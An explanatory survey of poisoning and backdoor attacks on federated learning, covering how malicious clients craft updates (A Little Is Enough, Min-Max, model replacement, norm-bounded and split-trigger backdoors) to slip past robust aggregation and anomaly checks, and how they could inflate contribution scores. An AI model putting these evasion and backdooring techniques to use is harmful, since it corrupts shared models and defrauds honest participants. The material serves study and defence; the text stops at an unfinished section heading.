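# Poisoning attacks and update-inspecting defences in federated learning, and why they miss manipulation of contribution scores

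## How federated training works and what a malicious client can change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines the changes from many clients into one shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typed words make good training data but are often too private or too bulky to upload. Google now uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. Hospitals and banks are also interested, because they often may not share records with one another.

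The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. A malicious client can send changes that damage the model, which is called poisoning. Researchers have built many defences that inspect what clients send and discard or shrink whatever looks harmful or unusual. A newer group of attacks leaves the model's accuracy largely unchanged and instead manipulates the credit each client receives for the model, which may determine how much the client is paid.

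### One training round

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the model's errors on the training data. Federated training does this in rounds. The server picks some clients and sends them the current parameters, called the global model. Each client makes one or more training passes over its own data, then sends back its update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model, and starts the next round. A model trained on phones typically needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019).

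McMahan and his co-authors proposed the averaging rule that most systems still use, federated averaging or FedAvg. It gives each client a weight proportional to the amount of data it trained on:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here wₜ is the global model in round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total across the clients in the round.

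Suppose a model has two parameters, currently (1.00, 2.00), and three clients, A, B and C, have 100, 300 and 600 examples. A reports the update (+0.4, −0.2), B reports (+0.2, 0) and C reports (+0.1, −0.1). Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the first parameter moves by 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.16 and the second by −0.02 + 0 − 0.06 = −0.08. The new global model is (1.16, 1.92).

Suppose A is malicious and wants the first parameter to fall by 0.5 instead of rising. B and C together raise it by 0.12, so A needs a value x for which 0.1x + 0.12 = −0.5, and it sends −6.2. Even the smallest client in the round can determine the result this way, because a plain average doesn't limit the influence of any one update. But the honest clients' values for that parameter lie between 0.1 and 0.4, so a server that inspects each update can easily detect −6.2. Much of the research on poisoning is about attackers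 who try to do damage with less conspicuous values.

### Why honest updates differ

Clients in federated learning usually hold different kinds of data. A phone holds what one person typed, and a children's hospital holds few records of dementia. Such data are called non-IID, meaning that they are not independent and identically distributed. If the training examples were instead divided among clients at random, the data would be IID. Each client would hold a small representative sample of the whole, and honest updates would look roughly alike.

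Avent and colleagues list several ways in which clients' data can differ. The same word looks different in two people's handwriting. Some labels appear only in certain places (outside zoos, kangaroos are found only in Australia). Two people may give the same sentence opposite labels because their tastes differ, and some clients hold far more data than others. Most experiments simulate only the uneven spread of labels, by taking a standard image collection and giving each client pictures from only some of the classes.

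When clients hold different kinds of data, honest updates scatter widely, so an update's distance from the others is weak evidence of malice. A rule that drops outlying updates will sometimes drop those from the only hospital that sees a rare disease. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, lists such non-IID data among the conditions that strengthen poisoning and weaken the usual defences. A client that appears to supply a class the others lack will also look useful to the server, and at least one attack on contribution scores relies on this.

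### A few institutions or millions of phones

Federated systems take two main forms, which give an attacker very different opportunities. In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them. The server can identify each one, and nearly all take part in every round. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices. There can be up to about ten billion in principle, of which the server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round. A given device will probably take part at most once, and the server keeps no record of it between rounds.

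A dishonest hospital in a group of ten can do far more harm than a dishonest phone among millions, because the hospital makes up a tenth of the membership, takes part in every round, and can adjust its behaviour as training goes on. Contribution scores also suit cross-silo training best, since a server can only pay a client that it can recognise.

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of poisoning under realistic conditions, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider manipulated updates unlikely to be a major risk in cross-silo training, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. That is a fair argument about sabotage by an outsider who has broken in, but it applies much less to a participant that cheats for its own gain. Avent and colleagues point out that members of a consortium may be business competitors, and once they are paid according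 to their contributions, each has a reason to look more useful than it is.

### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal private data even though the data stay on the client's device. A keyboard model often has parameters tied to individual words, and the parameters that change show which words the user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

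Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 12, 30 and 25, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. A and B agree on 45, A and C on 81, and B and C on 20. A sends 12 + 45 + 81 = 138, which wraps to 38. B sends 30 − 45 + 20 = 5. C sends 25 − 81 − 20 = −76, which wraps to 24. Each number alone looks random to the server, but their sum is 38 + 5 + 24 = 67, the true total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The full protocol also works when up to a third of the clients drop out partway. Each client gives the others encrypted fragments of its secrets, which the server can use to rebuild and remove a missing client's masks. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protection.

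Secure aggregation hides the individual client updates that most defences inspect. A server that sees only the total cannot tell which update was unusual, so it would miss the −6.2 in the earlier example. There are a few workarounds, one of which uses a handful of secure sums to approximate the geometric median, a kind of average that outliers affect less. For most robust rules, Avent and colleagues did not know of an efficient way to combine them with secure aggregation. Scoring each client by its own update also requires the server to see that update, so the question of whether update inspection can catch score manipulation arises mostly in systems without secure aggregation.

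### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, a malicious client tampers with its training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it writes the update itself and may skip training. Data poisoning also works by changing the update, so a defence that could stop any bad update would stop both attacks.

A client that writes its own update can send values that no tampering with data could produce. In an example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, part of a model computes max(x, y), the larger of two numbers. The gradient, the slope that training follows, is always 0 or 1 with respect to x, whatever the data. Tampering with data can therefore never produce a 5 there, but a client that writes its own update can send one. Researchers who want to assume the worst assume a Byzantine client, which may send anything. The term comes from the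 study of unreliable computer networks.

Some attacks combine the two methods. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) describe a client that trains on real data plus a few synthetic examples, then shrinks or corrects its update if it differs too much from what an honest client would send.

### The attacker's means

A claim that an attack works, or that a defence stops it, means little unless the reader knows the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Three quantities in the threat model matter most.

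Experiments have been least realistic about the share of malicious clients. The papers on accuracy-lowering attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed commonly assume 20 to 50 per cent. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of its clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent a practical ceiling for data poisoning across many devices, and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone's software. *XFED* (2026), which presents a model-poisoning attack, still tests shares from 1 to 30 per cent, including in a simulation where the server picks 100 of 10,000 clients per round. Even at 1 per cent, each round includes one attacker on average. These ceilings do not carry over to a ten-member consortium, where a single malicious member already makes up 10 per cent.

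Attackers also differ in what they know. Every participating client receives the global model, so it can usually inspect the parameters, at least from the last round it joined. Assuming that it also sees the other clients' updates is much stronger. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, the first model-poisoning attack on contribution scores, assume that the attacker knows which scoring method the server uses but sees neither the other clients' data nor its own score. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker sees the honest clients' updates before the server combines them. Gao and colleagues say their attacker sees only how the global model changes from round to round, but their algorithm takes its reference direction from the median of the honest updates, which such a client could not see. Results that depend on seeing other clients'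 updates are weaker evidence of what an ordinary dishonest participant could do.

Malicious clients may also collude, either by coordinating within a round or by passing on what they learned to clients in later rounds. Coordinated updates can be both more damaging and harder to detect. A single party or a small group can also run many clients, which Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe as a Sybil attack in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. Attacks on contribution scores can work without collusion. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, one client out of ten acts alone.

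### What the attacker wants

The oldest goal of poisoning is to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, in what is called an untargeted attack. Even this can go unnoticed if the attacker is patient. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a company whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85, because it has no attack-free training run to compare with.

A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In one published example, the model learns to label green cars as birds and classifies everything else correctly. Accuracy on an ordinary test set barely changes because almost no test images show green cars.

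An attacker may also want to raise its contribution score, the server's measure of how much a client helped the model. Xu and colleagues imagine several banks that train a model together and divide the profit by contribution. A bank with poor data that inflates its score takes money from the others, but it still wants the model to be good because it uses the model too. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* also considers an attacker who tries to lower a chosen rival's score.

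The last goal is to distort the model's explanations. Engineers often check an image model with a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that drove its prediction. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2025), malicious clients altered the colours of their training pictures so that the maps shifted away from the relevant object. The overlap between the maps' peak regions fell by up to 35 per cent, while accuracy stayed above 96 per cent on every dataset tested.

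Only the untargeted attack has to reduce ordinary accuracy to succeed, though the other three sometimes reduce it too. Gao and colleagues compared final accuracy with and without their score-raising attack on nine pairings of image dataset and network. The attacked model ended between 4.4 percentage points below the clean one and 7.1 points above it, and it was worse in six of the nine cases. Label flipping, a standard untargeted attack, lowered accuracy by 6.9 to 13.3 points in the same set-up. A server with no clean run for comparison would find a gap of two or three points hard to interpret, particularly when the honest clients' data are already uneven.

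Gao and colleagues formalise the attack as an optimisation problem. The client maximises its contribution score subject to limits on the change in the model's final accuracy, the update's distance from a reference set of honest updates, and the update's norm. An attacker who stays within these limits passes server checks for both damage to the model and unusual updates.

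## Attacks that lower the model's accuracy

Under FedAvg, one client can carry out an untargeted attack with a single huge value, like the −6.2 in the earlier example. Researchers have therefore concentrated on attacking servers that use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of a minority of bad updates. Most of the attacks below target Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, and the median takes the middle value of each parameter.

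### Flipped labels, flipped signs and random noise

Label flipping is a simple form of data poisoning. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, replaced each label l with L − l − 1, where L is the number of classes. With the digits 0 to 9, a 0 becomes a 9 and a 3 becomes a 6. A client can do this without knowing anything about the other clients or the server.

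A client that flips signs trains honestly and then multiplies its update by −c. Suppose the malicious clients hold a share f of the total weight, and every honest client sends roughly the same update u. FedAvg then yields

(1 − f)u − f·c·u = [1 − f(1 + c)]u

With f = 0.2 and c = 1, the result is 0.6u, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. To reverse the direction, the attacker needs c above 4, which makes the malicious updates more than four times as long as the honest ones and therefore easy to spot.

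A client can also add random noise to its update. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) draws the noise from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1. Small noise does little damage because it is unrelated to the direction in which the model is learning.

Fang and colleagues tried label flipping and a noise attack with 20 malicious clients out of 100. With a simple model on the MNIST handwritten digits, neither attack raised the error rate by more than two percentage points under any of the three robust rules. On microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue, label flipping raised the error from 17 to 37 per cent under the trimmed mean and noise raised it to 25 per cent, but label flipping had no effect under the median.

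*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) suggests that label flipping often fails because the updates it produces probably fall on both sides of the honest ones, so the middle value hardly moves. A more effective attacker puts every malicious value on the same side.

### A Little Is Enough

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that lowers accuracy with shifts small enough to look honest. For each parameter, every malicious client sends μ − zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The attacker wants the largest z at which the malicious values still become the median.

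Let N be the number of clients and m the number of malicious ones. The malicious clients are a minority, so to control the median they need some honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out than their own. The number they need is

s = ⌊N/2 + 1⌋ − m

If the N − m honest values follow a normal distribution, the share of them that do not lie further out is φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker therefore takes the largest z for which

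φ(z) < (N − m − s) / (N − m)

With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, s is 26 − 24 = 2. The right-hand side is 24/26, or 0.923, and a table of the normal distribution gives z ≈ 1.43. When the values are sorted from lowest to highest, the two lowest honest values come first, the 24 malicious values fill places 3 to 26, and the other honest values follow. The median of 50 values is the average of the 25th and 26th, which are both malicious.

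The first version of the paper divided by all 50 clients instead, which gives 0.96 and z = 1.75. At that distance, only about one of 26 honest values would lie further out, but two are required. Later papers, such as *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022), divide by the number of honest clients.

The damage depends on how widely the honest values scatter. If μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the median falls from 0.2 to 0.06 and the parameter still moves the right way, but more slowly. If σ is 0.3, the median becomes −0.23 and the parameter moves backwards. The published version of *A Little Is Enough* states the condition that the variance between the clients' gradients has to be high enough.

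The formula also gives a much smaller z when attackers are few. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, z is about 0.29. With one out of ten it is negative, so a lone member of a small consortium cannot control the median this way. *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a defence, reports that the formula's z was ineffective in a cross-silo test, and the researchers chose a value above 1 by trial.

Baruch and colleagues also tested shifts of 1.5σ with 12 malicious clients out of 51, although the corrected formula allows only about 0.36σ. The attack still worked, so the malicious values can do damage without ever becoming the median.

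"A Little Is Enough" tested an attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes, by shifting the updates of 20 per cent of clients by 1σ. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6 per cent, which is low by today's standards. The attack reduced that figure by 66 per cent of its value under Krum, 45 per cent under the trimmed mean and 28 per cent under plain averaging. Averaging did best because the honest majority diluted the shift to 0.2σ, although it would have given no protection against an extreme value such as −6.2.

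Krum does badly because a malicious update can lie closer to the honest updates than they lie to each other. If the honest values of each of d parameters vary independently with standard deviation σ, two honest updates lie about σ√(2d) apart, while a malicious update lies about σ√((1 + z²)d) from an honest one. The malicious update is therefore closer when z is below 1. The malicious updates are also identical, so each has several neighbours at distance zero.

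The attacker needs μ and σ but can estimate them without seeing the honest clients' updates. It first trains its own clients honestly, then estimates both numbers from their updates. This works if the malicious clients' data resemble everyone else's, so it is less reliable with non-IID data.

### Inner-product manipulation

Robust rules usually come with a proof that their output stays within a certain distance of the honest mean. Xie and colleagues showed that this does not guarantee that training reduces the model's error. The error falls only if the server's output points in broadly the same direction as the honest mean, meaning that their inner product (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) is positive. Late in training, the honest mean shrinks towards zero while the random differences between clients remain, so an output can lie close to the honest mean and still point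 the opposite way.

Their attack sends −ε times the mean of the honest updates, and the best ε depends on the aggregation rule. Against the median, the malicious values should be large in magnitude. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which comes from an honest client but has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

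Against Krum, ε should be small. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients that all send −0.1. Krum adds up each value's squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and keeps the value with the lowest total. The total for −0.1 is 0.0244, and the lowest honest total is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum chooses −0.1.

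Experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients confirmed both patterns. The median failed for every positive ε tested, and Krum failed for values up to 1 but withstood ε = 10. Krum had also withstood an earlier attack that sent a greatly enlarged reversed update, so shrinking the update made the attack succeed. The set-up heavily favoured the attacker, because 12 clients were malicious in the median tests and 11 in the Krum tests, and all of them could see every honest update.

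Researchers still use both 2019 attacks to test new defences. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) tests a trimmed mean against both. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026), A Little Is Enough still degraded Krum and its variant Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates.

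### Attacks fitted to a known rule

An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can search for the worst update that the rule will let through. Fang and colleagues set this up as an optimisation problem. Let s be a vector that holds +1 for each parameter that would rise without an attack and −1 for each that would fall. Let w be the global model the server would produce without an attack, and w′ the model it produces with one. The attacker chooses the malicious updates that maximise

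sᵀ(w − w′)

which is the total distance by which the attack pushes the parameters against their natural direction.

Against Krum, the attacker starts with a large λ and builds a model equal to the last global model minus λs. It simulates Krum and halves λ until Krum selects the model. The other malicious clients send near-copies, which give the model the close neighbours that Krum's selection rule favours.

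To attack the trimmed mean or the median, the attacker sends values just below the smallest honest value if the parameter would otherwise rise, and just above the largest if it would otherwise fall. The attack works even when the trimmed mean removes every malicious value. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and send the lowest values, the server drops those 20 along with the 20 highest, which are all honest. It then averages the 60 lowest honest values, so the result is too low.

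The strongest version of the attack requires knowing all the honest updates. In the weaker version, the attacker estimates s, μ and σ by training its own clients honestly, and against the trimmed mean it sends values three to four standard deviations from μ. In one test with 20 malicious clients out of 100, it guessed the direction of 76 per cent of the parameters correctly. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, of a neural network trained on MNIST in that 2019 study.

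| Rule | No attack | Noise | Label flipping | Fitted attack, own clients' data only | Fitted attack, all honest updates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

When the attacker could not see the honest updates, the attack was only slightly weaker against Krum but lost more of its effect against the trimmed mean. Guessing the wrong aggregation rule weakened the attack more. On a simpler model, an attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error unchanged at 14 per cent, and one designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12 to 15 per cent.

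### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, designed two attacks for an attacker who does not know the rule. They write the malicious update as

g′ = ḡ + γp

where ḡ is the mean of the honest updates the attacker knows, p is a harmful direction, and γ sets how far to go. The earlier attacks fit the same template, as *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out. In A Little Is Enough, p is −σ. In inner-product manipulation it is −ḡ, so γ = 1.1 gives −0.1ḡ.

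A larger γ does more damage if the server accepts the update, and it also makes the update stand out more. Choosing γ is therefore the attacker's main problem. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr let the honest updates set the limit. In Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖g′ − gᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

Suppose four honest clients train a model with two parameters and send the updates (0.4, 0.3), (0.4, −0.3), (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3). Their mean is (0.2, 0), and the largest distance between any two is about 0.72. The attacker wants to lower the first parameter, so it sends (0.2 − γ, 0). The honest updates furthest from this are the two that begin with 0.4, so the constraint is (0.2 + γ)² + 0.3² ≤ 0.52. The largest permitted γ is about 0.46, which makes the malicious update about (−0.26, 0). No honest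 update lowers the first parameter, but a server that checks only the largest distances would not detect the malicious one.

Min-Sum compares sums of squared distances:

Σᵢ ‖g′ − gᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

Expanding the squares shows that this holds exactly when the malicious update is no further from the honest mean than the most distant honest update. In the example the limit on γ falls to 0.36, and the malicious update is (−0.16, 0).

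When there are few attackers, Min-Sum still allows a larger shift than the formula in A Little Is Enough. The squared length of the vector σ equals the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean, and the largest of these squared distances is at least the average. With p = −σ, Min-Sum therefore allows a γ of at least 1 even with a single attacker, while the earlier formula allows about 0.25 when 10 of 50 clients are malicious.

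Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10 malicious clients out of 50, where the attackers knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates. Under the trimmed mean, accuracy without an attack was 67.7 per cent. Min-Max lowered it by 38.7 percentage points, Min-Sum by 27.9 and A Little Is Enough by 19.4. Under Krum, accuracy without an attack was 53.5 per cent, and Min-Sum lowered it by 30.2 points, compared with 13.7 for Min-Max. Min-Sum's tighter limit keeps the malicious update closer to the honest ones, so Krum is more likely to select it.

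The direction p matters as much as the distance. With Krum on MNIST, pushing against the honest mean raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while reversing the sign of every parameter lowered it by 24.1. Small shifts can also improve the model. On a dataset of customer purchases, those of A Little Is Enough raised Krum's accuracy by 17.7 points, because they acted as a mild regulariser (a disturbance that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely). To choose a direction, the attacker can test several on a small simulated federation, for instance with 20 honest and 4 malicious clients. The direction that did the most damage in simulation also did the most damage in the real run.

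### Attackers who do not communicate

In the attacks described so far, the malicious clients usually pool their data to estimate the honest mean and then send the same or nearly the same update. An attacker controlling 20 per cent of a million phones would have to coordinate 200,000 devices, and firewalls might detect the traffic. *XFED* removes the need for coordination because each malicious client uses only its own data and the global models it has received.

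The malicious client trains honestly to obtain an update φ, then sends φ + μψ. In the stronger of two variants, ψ is a vector of length 1 that points opposite to φ. The client cannot see how widely the honest updates scatter, so it estimates the scaling factor μ from how much the global model changed in past rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median of those changes and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that median. If a parameter changed by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40 over five rounds, the median is 0.03, the deviation is 0.01, and the result is 0.07. The unusually large change of 0.40 does not inflate the result. The scaling factor μ is the length of the vector of these results.

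The method assumes that, after enough rounds, honest models are about as far from each other as successive global models are. It also assumes that the client has seen many rounds, so it suits a hospital better than a phone that takes part once.

With 20 per cent malicious clients on MNIST, XFED's stronger variant lowered accuracy by 15.2 points under the trimmed mean, 12.5 under Multi-Krum and 12.2 under the median. Min-Sum, whose malicious clients pooled their updates, lowered it by 11.0, 10.3 and 12.5 points under the same rules, so XFED's attackers lost almost nothing by not coordinating. The gap between attacks was widest under Clipped-Clustering, which shortens long updates and groups similar ones. XFED lowered accuracy by 80 points there and Min-Max by 24. XFED did the least damage under FLTrust, whose server compares each update with one it computes from a small trusted dataset. Accuracy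 under FLTrust fell by 1.8 to 8.8 points across eight test settings.

### Aiming at a chosen loss of accuracy

A sudden collapse in accuracy would alert any server, so an attacker may prefer a moderate loss that it can control. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FedSA, an attack that steers the global model towards a reference model of known, mediocre quality. The attacker can obtain this reference model by stopping training early, for example when its accuracy is 10 per cent lower than a fully trained model's.

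The method comes from sliding mode control, a technique that engineers use to keep machines on course despite disturbances. Let e be the difference between the reference model and the current global model. The malicious clients adjust their updates so that e follows the equation

de/dt = −ke − C

Its solution approaches −C/k exponentially. The global model ends at the reference model if C = 0 and at a fixed offset from it otherwise, so the attacker can change the target during training by changing C. The constant k sets the speed. At k = 0.1, about 37 per cent of the initial gap to the target remains after 10 rounds and 5 per cent after 30. A further term pushes the model back whenever the honest clients move it off this path.

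Pan and colleagues prove that the model converges to the target, and report that FedSA reaches a chosen accuracy with fewer malicious clients than earlier attacks, using 10 per cent by default. The proof depends on strong conditions. The control formula divides by a malicious update's effect on the server's output, so it breaks down if the aggregation rule discards the update and the effect is zero. The proof also requires this effect to vary smoothly, whereas Krum jumps from one client's update to another's. The formula also includes the honest clients' movements, which an ordinary participant cannot observe. The guarantee concerns the model's parameters, so the attacker knows the final accuracy in advance only if it steers the model to the reference model itself.

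### How much room the honest updates leave

In nearly all these attacks, a malicious update can go further without standing out when the honest updates differ more from one another. Fang and colleagues note that if all honest models were identical, an attacker would have little room to deviate from them. They found that attacks generally did more damage as the clients' data became more non-IID, as did Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing, the Min-Max attack lowered the accuracy of Multi-Krum from 86.6 to 7.1 per cent.

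Attacks are also much less effective when the server samples clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with 10 of the 50 clients taking part in each round. Min-Max then lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 6.5 points instead of 38.7, because in many rounds the server picked few or no malicious clients, and the honest ones could repair the damage. In a consortium where every member takes part in every round, the honest clients have no such rounds in which to recover.

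## Backdoor attacks that leave ordinary accuracy unchanged

A trigger is the feature of an input that sets off a backdoor. It can be a mark added to an image, such as a few bright pixels in a corner, or something natural, such as the colour of a car or the first words of a sentence. Researchers measure a backdoor by its success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label.

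In the simplest method, a malicious client adds mislabelled examples to its data and trains as usual, but averaging dilutes the effect. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) added 1,000 mislabelled copies of one picture to the data of one of ten clients, and the global model still classified the picture correctly.

### Model replacement

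Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, overcame the dilution by working out which update would turn the global model into a model of the attacker's choice. Their server combines updates by the rule

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η / N) Σₖ Δₖ

Here N is the number of clients in the whole system, the sum covers the clients in the round, and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far each round moves the model. The attacker first trains a backdoored model X, starting from wₜ and mixing backdoor examples with correctly labelled ones. It then sets wₜ₊₁ equal to X and solves for its own update Δₐ:

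Δₐ = (N / η)(X − wₜ) − Σₖ≠ₐ Δₖ

The attacker cannot see the other clients' updates. Late in training, though, these mostly reflect quirks of each client's data and largely cancel out, so the attacker can drop the last term:

Δₐ ≈ (N / η)(X − wₜ)

Suppose the global model is (1.00, 2.00) and the backdoored model is (1.03, 1.96). The difference is (0.03, −0.04), which has length 0.05. With 100 clients and η = 1, the attacker multiplies it by 100 and sends (3, −4), which has length 5. The server divides this by 100 and gets the backdoored model. If honest updates have a length of about 0.1, the malicious one is 50 times as long.

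The factor was 100 in both of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main tasks, image classification on CIFAR-10 and next-word prediction on Reddit posts. One malicious client taking part in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without affecting accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually. When attackers could take part repeatedly, one who controlled 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 clients did as well as one who controlled 20 per cent and only poisoned their data.

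Honest updates soon overwrite a backdoor planted early in training, because at that stage they are large and point in similar directions, so they do not cancel out. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement, which requires a stronger attacker, less realistic than slower poisoning over many rounds.

### Training within a length limit

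A server that sees individual updates can counter model replacement with norm clipping, which shortens any update longer than a limit S to length S. With S = 0.1, the update (3, −4) becomes (0.06, −0.08), and the model moves only 2 per cent of the way to the attacker's target.

The attacker can respond by keeping its update within the limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues scale the backdoored update by S / ‖X − wₜ‖, which makes it exactly as long as the server allows. If the server keeps S secret, the attacker can estimate it by training several models honestly and measuring the length of their updates, since the server can't reject most honest clients. A more careful version enforces the limit during training. Whenever the malicious client's model moves further than S from the global model, the client moves it back to that distance and continues training, so it looks for the best backdoor within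 the limit. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) traces this version to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019).

The attacker can also spread the backdoor over several clients, each of which sends an update of permitted length. In the word-prediction task, five malicious clients in a round of 100 achieved a 50 per cent success rate with updates of ordinary length. When the server clipped updates and added random noise, the attack still worked with 50 malicious clients among 1,000. Stricter clipping and more noise stopped it but greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

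Some backdoors need smaller updates than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53.3 to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" halved the length to 26.7, because the model's existing predictions for the next word were weaker.

### Alternating minimisation

Bhagoji and colleagues had the server test each client's update on a validation set and compare its distances to the other updates with their distances from each other. They trained a model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with ten clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client aimed to make the model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker.

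The client achieved this by multiplying its malicious update by ten, but both checks caught it. The client then added two terms to its training objective, one for ordinary accuracy and one for the distance from the previous round's average honest update. The resulting updates passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

Alternating minimisation pursues the two goals in separate steps. In each training pass, the client takes one step towards misclassifying the sandal and multiplies only that step by a boosting factor. It then takes ten steps that restore ordinary accuracy and bring the update closer to the honest average. From the second round on, the global model misclassified the sandal with high confidence. The malicious update's validation accuracy stayed close to the global model's, and its distances from other updates overlapped with the distances between honest clients' updates.

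The attack also worked against Krum, which chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Krum does no averaging, so a boosting factor of 2 was enough. However, the attacker only had to get a single picture misclassified, which is much easier than making a trigger work on any image. On the other hand, the clients' data were IID, which makes an unusual update easier to spot.

### Splitting the trigger among clients

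The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), published in 2020, splits the trigger among several malicious clients. If the trigger is four small bars in the corner of an image, each of four clients trains with only one bar, and the attacker later uses all four together. In the reported experiments, this made the backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than when one client trained with the whole trigger.

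Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that this comparison changes both the trigger and the number of attackers, since DBA uses four attackers instead of one. They reviewed 19 studies of such attacks and found none that compared split and whole triggers used by the same attackers. They then ran that comparison in 875 simulated training runs, mostly with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round.

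Adding attackers who all used the whole trigger raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and model. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and whole triggers were tuned equally. Lian and colleagues also recreated the DBA designers' set-up, in which malicious clients send scaled updates one after another. A single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four clients that each attacked once with the whole trigger.

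Splitting the trigger did help when its bars were far apart. After a further 100 rounds without any attack, the backdoor's success rate in a CIFAR-10 model trained with the bars in the four corners of the image was 16.6 points higher than in one trained with the whole trigger. With DBA's compact layout, the split trigger's success rate was 9.6 points lower than the whole trigger's. Models trained on the split trigger did not learn the bars as one combined trigger. Their most effective single bar worked 86 per cent as often as the full set (the median across models), compared with 19 per cent for models trained on the whole trigger.

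Splitting the trigger gave attackers little protection against defences. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust accepted 58 per cent of the updates with split triggers and 64 per cent of those with the whole trigger. The experiments used five random seeds per setting and tested small patches in image classification, so the results may not carry over to text or to natural triggers.

### Rare inputs and seldom-updated parameters

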